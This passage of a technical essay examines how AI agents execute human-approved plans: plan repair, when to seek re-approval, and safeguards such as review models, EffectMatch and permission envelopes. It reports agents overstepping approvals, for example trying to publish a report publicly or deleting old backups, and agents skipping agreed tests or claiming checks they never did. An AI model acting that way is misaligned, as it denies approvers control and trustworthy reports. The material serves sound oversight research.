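Completing more of the plan doesn't guarantee success either. When Oota and colleagues enforced the planning modes on the bug-fixing tasks, DeepSeek completed every step of its sequential plans and fixed 39.5 percent of the bugs. It completed only 16 percent of the steps in its hierarchical plans, partly because these were much longer and it could take only a limited number of actions, yet it fixed 44.2 percent of the bugs.

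A departure from the plan can be a serious error. In the web-research runs, 65 of the 281 recorded errors involved a failure to follow the plan. Annotators rated 52 of those (80 percent) as high-impact, compared with 46 percent of all errors. The annotators were looking for errors, so the count leaves out departures that helped.

The best evidence that plans help is that all four models Liu and colleagues tested fixed fewer bugs when the plan was removed. But this measures the value of having the plan, including any benefit to an agent that follows it only loosely. To measure the effect of a particular departure, researchers would have to resume a run from the point where the agent leaves the plan, and compare the results of letting it continue with those of making it return to the plan.

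Even then, the approver may have wanted more than a successful fix. The shop's owner might have approved a plan with a reproduction step because they wanted to keep the new test for £100 orders. If the agent skips that step and repairs the comparison correctly, the run would pass the benchmark, but the owner would not have the test.

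## When an approved plan fails during execution

Sometimes an agent can't continue without changing the plan, for example because a door that should open is locked or a server that should hold a backup is full. The person who approved the plan may not have agreed to that change.

### Noticing that a plan has stopped working

A robot can check as it goes whether the rest of its plan will still work. Shakey did this with a program called PLANEX, which Fikes, Hart and Nilsson described in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972). PLANEX used a table of the facts that each remaining part of the plan depends on. A planner can compute such a table by working backwards from the goal. The table has four rows for the plan "open, go, close", which takes the robot from room 1 to room 2 and leaves the door closed.

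| Steps still to run | What must be true now |
|---|---|
| open, go, close | robot in room 1, door closed |
| go, close | robot in room 1, door open |
| close | robot in room 2, door open |
| none | robot in room 2, door closed |

During execution, PLANEX picks the shortest remaining part of the plan whose conditions hold. If someone has already opened the door, the robot skips "open". If a draught then blows the door shut, the robot goes back a row and opens it. Neither event requires replanning.

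The table doesn't help when the model is wrong. Suppose the door is locked and the model doesn't allow for that. The robot tries "open" and nothing happens, but the first row still matches, so the robot would keep trying forever. The planner has to correct its model and then change the plan.

The abstract plan ignores the door, so a table for it has only one condition for the step "go": the robot must be in room 1. The draught doesn't affect this condition, but carrying the robot to room 3 would. If the abstract conditions still hold after a failure, the rest of the abstract plan is still correct at its own level, although the planner may be unable to fill in the details.

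### Repairing the plan or starting again

After a failure, the planner can repair the old plan or make a new one from the current state. Nebel and Koehler proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (1995) that, in the worst case, repairing a plan is as hard as making a new one. Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be strictly harder, because the planner has to find the working plan closest to the original rather than any plan that works.

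Repair may be easier in typical cases. In experiments by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues in *Plan Stability* (2006), repair kept plans closer to the original than replanning did, and it could also be faster. They measured the distance between two plans by counting the steps that appear in one but not the other.

A revised plan with few changes is easier for an approver to check, but counting changed steps treats all steps alike. Dropping the backup step counts as one change, while adding two harmless steps to free disk space counts as two, so the second revision scores as less stable.

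Reconsidering a plan also takes time, even when nothing is wrong with the plan. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider much more often. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and the cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, partly because they could switch to better opportunities. If a person has approved the original plan, though, such a switch replaces it when it would still have worked.

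A hierarchy lets a robot check the details of its plan after every step, but reconsider the abstract plan only when a fact that plan depends on has changed or when the robot can't repair the details. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's household robot, which plans the details of each step only when it reaches that step, works roughly this way.

### When the agent should ask again

This division between outline and details suggests a rule for re-approval. If repairing a failure changes a step, effect or limit at the level the person approved, the agent has to ask again. Otherwise, the approval still covers the repaired plan.

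To apply the rule, the agent combines what it has already done with what it now plans to do, then ignores details below the approved level. The result must consist of the approved steps in the approved order, with the approved effects. The combined work, including failed attempts, must also stay within the approved limits. If a person approved 60 minutes of work and the first attempt failed after 50, the repair can take at most ten minutes.

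Planning never forces such a question if the hierarchy has the downward refinement property (DRP) and the model is accurate. The DRP also helps after some failures during execution. Suppose the draught closes the door while the robot is still in room 1. The planner now has a new problem that starts from the current state. The draught changed no high-ranked fact, so the remaining approved steps still solve this problem at the abstract level. The DRP covers every problem in the domain, so the planner can fill in those steps unless the goal has become unreachable.

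The argument no longer applies if the failure changed a high-ranked fact or showed that the model was wrong. If door 1 turns out to be locked and nobody has the key, the robot has to ask before it uses door 2. In a hierarchy without the downward refinement property (DRP), planning alone can force such changes to the approved plan, so an approver should expect them.

Even when a repair exists, the planner might choose one with an unapproved effect, such as switching off the alarm. Unless ordered monotonicity rules this out, each repair needs to be checked for such effects. Coding agents don't guarantee that a repair exists or that it will have only approved effects. They also often depart from their plans when nothing has gone wrong.

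A person can also approve some changes in advance. If the approved plan for the two rooms includes "use door 2 if door 1 won't open", the robot can switch doors without asking.

### A backup that fails

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to store customer records in a new format. The agent proposes this plan, and the owner approves it on the condition that the shop is offline for no more than 60 minutes:

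1. Take the shop offline.
2. Back up the whole database to the office server.
3. Convert the customer table and delete the old columns.
4. Check that every customer record survived.
5. Put the shop back online.

The backup fails because the office server's disk is full. The agent has several ways to continue.

| What the agent does | What changes at the approved level | Does the rule require approval? |
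|---|---|---|
| deletes its own temporary files and tries again | nothing | no |
| compresses the backup so that it fits | nothing | no |
| saves the backup on a rented cloud server | where the backup goes | yes |
| backs up only the customer table | how much the backup covers | yes |
| skips the backup | an approved step disappears | yes |
| copies the database in small pieces, which takes two hours | the limit on time offline | yes |
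| deletes last year's backups to make room | nothing that the plan mentions | no |

The rule gives sensible answers for the first six. The owner left details such as compressing the backup to the agent. But if the agent skipped the backup itself, a mistake in step 3 would permanently destroy customer records instead of causing an inconvenience.

The last answer is wrong because the owner may need last year's backups for a tax inspection. The rule treats the backups as a detail only because the approved plan didn't mention them. The robot was able to switch off an alarm for the same reason, since its abstract plan left the alarm out. Such omissions are more dangerous after a failure, because the agent is then looking for actions that nobody considered when the owner read the plan.

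Deleting the old backups is also irreversible. The rule depends only on the level at which a change occurs, so it doesn't distinguish between reversible and irreversible repairs below the approved level. The owner could add a condition that the agent must always ask before destroying anything it did not create.

Irreversible steps also make asking later less useful. If the backup fails in step 2, the owner can call off the migration and lose only a few minutes of trade. If the agent skips the backup and the check in step 4 finds missing records, the owner can still stop the migration, but that won't bring the records back. The agent therefore has to resolve any doubt about the backup before step 3. Asking has a drawback here too, because the shop stays offline until the owner answers.

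A plan's cost can grow even when the approved steps stay the same. Compressing the database might require renting a large machine for an hour. The owner limited the database's time offline but not the spending, so the agent may rent the machine under the rule. As with the row of switches, an approver who cares about cost has to state a limit.

Finally, the rule needs steps precise enough to show whether a repair changes them. If step 2 had said "make sure we have a backup", the agent could argue that a copy of the customer table or last week's automatic backup was enough. The wording wouldn't make clear whether either choice changes the step, so the language model that chose the repair would also decide whether it needed permission. A test would settle more cases than a longer description. For instance, step 2 could require the agent to restore the backup on another machine and confirm that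 every table has the same number of records.

### What accepting a plan permits

When users accept a plan in Claude Code, they also choose whether they or a second model will review the agent's later actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user started the session with permission checks off, the first approval option turns them off again, with almost no further prompts. The setting applies to the agent's later actions whether or not they are part of the plan.

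The documentation describes two ways to plan again after approval, both started by the user. According to the documentation, auto mode, in which the second model does the reviewing, also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. In the migration, this would push the agent towards choosing a repair itself. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent also drafts a plan for approval before editing anything. It can enter plan mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous, which would let it come back with a revised plan.

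A reviewing model can catch some unapproved repairs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company much like the failed backup. An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewing model blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for permission.

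A missing step is harder to catch in this way. If the agent skips the backup, it takes no action that a reviewer could block. The reviewer would have to notice the omission later, when the agent tries to convert the table, by comparing that action with the plan.

The user can enforce some limits separately from the plan. A deny rule in Claude Code blocks a specified action in every permission mode, including the one with checks switched off. The shop's owner could use such a rule to protect the folder of old backups, but only if they foresaw the danger to it.

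### Writing down what the plan assumes

The migration plan failed because it assumed that the office server had enough space. Waypoint, the planning tool that Felder and colleagues built for coding agents, has the agent list such assumptions for the developer to review. The agent also records the basis for each one: the project's files, a named outside source, a check the agent will run later, or nothing. If the files don't support an assumption, the plan must either link it to a check or specify what happens if it is false. These entries resemble the conditions in PLANEX's table, except that a language model writes them and may miss some.

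Felder and colleagues first interviewed ten people who use coding agents. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. One engineer lost half an hour during deployment because of a section they had skipped.

In the main study, 16 developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising the plan with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. They made 20 requests for tests or other evidence with Waypoint and six in the ordinary mode. They also made more corrections to what the software should do, 15 with Waypoint and seven without it.

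When agents implemented the accepted plans without supervision, they followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to the Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 in the ordinary ones. In six of the seven failures in the ordinary plans, the agents skipped tests, final checks or delivery in small increments.

These failures were easy to miss because every implementation passed all the tests that Felder and colleagues had written for the two features. One agent stopped after the server-side work, without making the planned changes to the web and mobile versions. Another agreed to a developer's request to compare the result with every requirement at the end, but finished without doing so.

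The comparison doesn't show which part of Waypoint made the difference, because the tool changed how agents wrote plans, how developers reviewed them and how agents recorded their work. The developers also asked for different things in the two conditions, so the commitments may not have been equally hard to follow.

Felder and colleagues argue that an approval should lapse when the plan's scope, its assumptions or the evidence for them changes. This is stricter than the rule for the migration. Under it, the agent would have to ask about the full disk even if it could compress the backup, because the full disk disproves an assumption. The stricter policy would catch more surprises, but the agent would also ask about details the owner had left to it. The study didn't test either policy, because nobody could intervene while the agents worked.

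The developers were more willing to let an agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they scored no better on a short quiz about the project and the plan. A person may therefore feel more ready to approve a change without understanding it better.

### Approving an outcome

An owner can instead approve a complete list of changes and forbid all others, which avoids having to foresee every bad repair. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that works this way. In its main example, an agent must mark an invoice as paid. The approval lists only the change from "pending" to "paid", but the database has been set up to add a notification whenever an invoice changes.

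EffectMatch runs the update inside a database transaction, which the database can still cancel. It collects every change the update would cause, including the notification, and compares the changes with the approval. It makes the changes permanent if they match and cancels them all if they differ. If it can't confirm that it has collected every change, it doesn't count the step as a success, and later steps that depend on it can't start.

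Each approval covers one execution of one version of the plan, starting from one state of the task. If the company blocks the supplier after somebody approves the payment, the approval is no longer valid. A retry also needs new approval. This is stricter than letting the agent retry the backup on its own, but it makes sense when a payment's confirmation is lost, because a second attempt could pay the supplier twice. A software policy or a person can give the approval, so a retry doesn't always interrupt someone.

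Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch by adding faults to tasks from public benchmarks.

| Test | Ordinary safeguard | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|
| three database tasks, 27 runs with hidden faults | a rule that checked each command accepted all 27 | rejected all 27 |
| 12 business tasks, 117 runs that ended in a wrong state | cancelling after a tool error let many through | rejected all 117 |
| 206 business tasks, 618 runs without added faults | cancelling after a tool error withheld 21 correct results | kept all 618 |

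In the 21 runs in the last row, a tool returned an error and the agent recovered from it. A safeguard that cancelled the work after any error threw away successful repairs. EffectMatch compared the result with a saved correct one, so the agent could recover in any way that produced the right changes.

For the migration, the owner could approve the outcome "one new backup file appears on the office server, and nothing else there changes". Compressing the new file would stay within that approval, but deleting last year's backups would violate it, even though the owner never thought of them.

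This protection requires somebody to work out the correct changes before execution. Zhang and colleagues did so independently for only 15 of the tasks. For the 206 business tasks, they used the saved results of earlier clean runs. EffectMatch also can check only the parts of a system that it is connected to. If an outside service has already made a change, EffectMatch can stop the agent from building on it but can't undo it.

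Checking added a median of about one millisecond on 18 business tasks. Interruptions caused more inconvenience. In 90 runs, the program stopped after saving the correct result but before recording that the result had passed. In all 90, EffectMatch delayed the next step until the records could be reconciled.

### Approving limits, or one stage at a time

The outcomes of some plans can't be listed in advance because each step depends on what the previous one reveals. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when a person gives the agent permission to act. The first permission has to let the agent find things out while limiting what it can do next, and a later approval can extend that permission.

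The shop's owner could approve the migration in stages on this basis. At first, the agent could read the database and write a backup but not change any tables. It would get permission to convert the customer table only after a test showed that the backup could be restored. If the backup failed, the agent could try other ways of making one, but it couldn't skip the step. The owner would have to be available for the second approval unless a program could run the test and grant permission.

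A person can also approve a set of limits, sometimes called an envelope, within which the agent chooses every step. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, used this method in a chemistry laboratory. The agent had to find which of 28 reaction mixtures produced the most dye. It chose a sample to inject into a measuring instrument, read the result and chose the next one. Before it started, a researcher approved the objective, the measuring method, the volume of each injection, the number of injections and the list of permitted samples.

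Before any request could reach the instrument, software checked it against these limits. The agent made 465 tool calls during the experiment, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. In one, the agent tried to use the instrument before the researcher had switched on its access. The others were duplicate requests or conflicts over the instrument, such as a full queue. None involved an unapproved method or too many injections, so the experiment showed that the checks worked in practice but not how they would handle an agent that tried to break those limits.

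The agent handled ordinary failures without asking. When two samples seemed not to have reached the instrument properly, it marked them as possible failures and repeated one within its allowance. In the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results, whereas a system that asked for approval of every injection would have stopped at the first.

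The limits were easier to change. About 20 minutes after approving them, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The program had no way to amend an approved experiment, so the new number went directly into the record without passing through the approval step. The researcher had authority over the experiment, and the agent ultimately used exactly 20 injections. But a limit that someone can edit outside the approval step protects the approver only as long as everyone with access to the record respects it. Liu and colleagues report this as a weakness of their design.

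These limits also don't show whether an experiment is dangerous, because the checks covered the use of the instrument, not the chemistry. In the migration, a limit of 60 minutes offline would similarly stop a slow repair but allow a quick, destructive one.

### Too many questions or too few

Users soon pay little attention to an agent that asks about every action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run individual actions. It also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The reviewing model blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

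Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automatic review the default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Still, the drop within a session suggests that each extra question makes later ones less useful.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, which suggests that people are more willing to object to a whole proposal than to a single command. This doesn't prove that they review plans well, since most individual actions are safe and a user may reject a plan just to get a better one.

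An agent can ask fewer questions by asking about the information behind a group of actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email listing ten jobs. Its agent, Prudentia, can ask the user once whether to trust the email instead of asking about each job. On a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier agent with the same kind of security rules. Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests the rules would require and assumed a person would grant them, so they didn't measure how carefully people would read the email. If the email also contained a harmful job, a user who trusted the email would approve that job too.

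An agent that asks too little can change the outcome without anyone noticing. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had read routine instructions as giving them wider permission than anyone intended. Tests don't reliably expose such changes. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, altered software projects so that they no longer matched their documentation but still passed all their existing tests. One altered program was supposed to count only exact answers as correct but also accepted answers with a similar meaning, which changed what its scores meant.

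Sun and colleagues then asked eight language models to find 500 such alterations. Even with a method that organised the evidence for them, the best score on any of the three measures was 0.73 out of 1. In real coding sessions, the models also had trouble identifying decisions that a user later objected to. In one example, an agent's clean-up routine threatened to delete data the user wanted to keep. Automatic monitoring after the fact is therefore a poor substitute for asking before making a consequential change.

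Whether to ask the shop's owner about a repair depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do. A wrong guess about compression would do little, so asking about it mostly uses up attention that a later question may need. A wrong guess about skipping the backup or deleting old ones could permanently lose the owner's data, and a single question would prevent that. The question should look more like a small plan than a permission prompt, saying that the office server is full, that the backup would fit on a rented cloud server for a stated price, and that the shop will stay offline until the owner replies.
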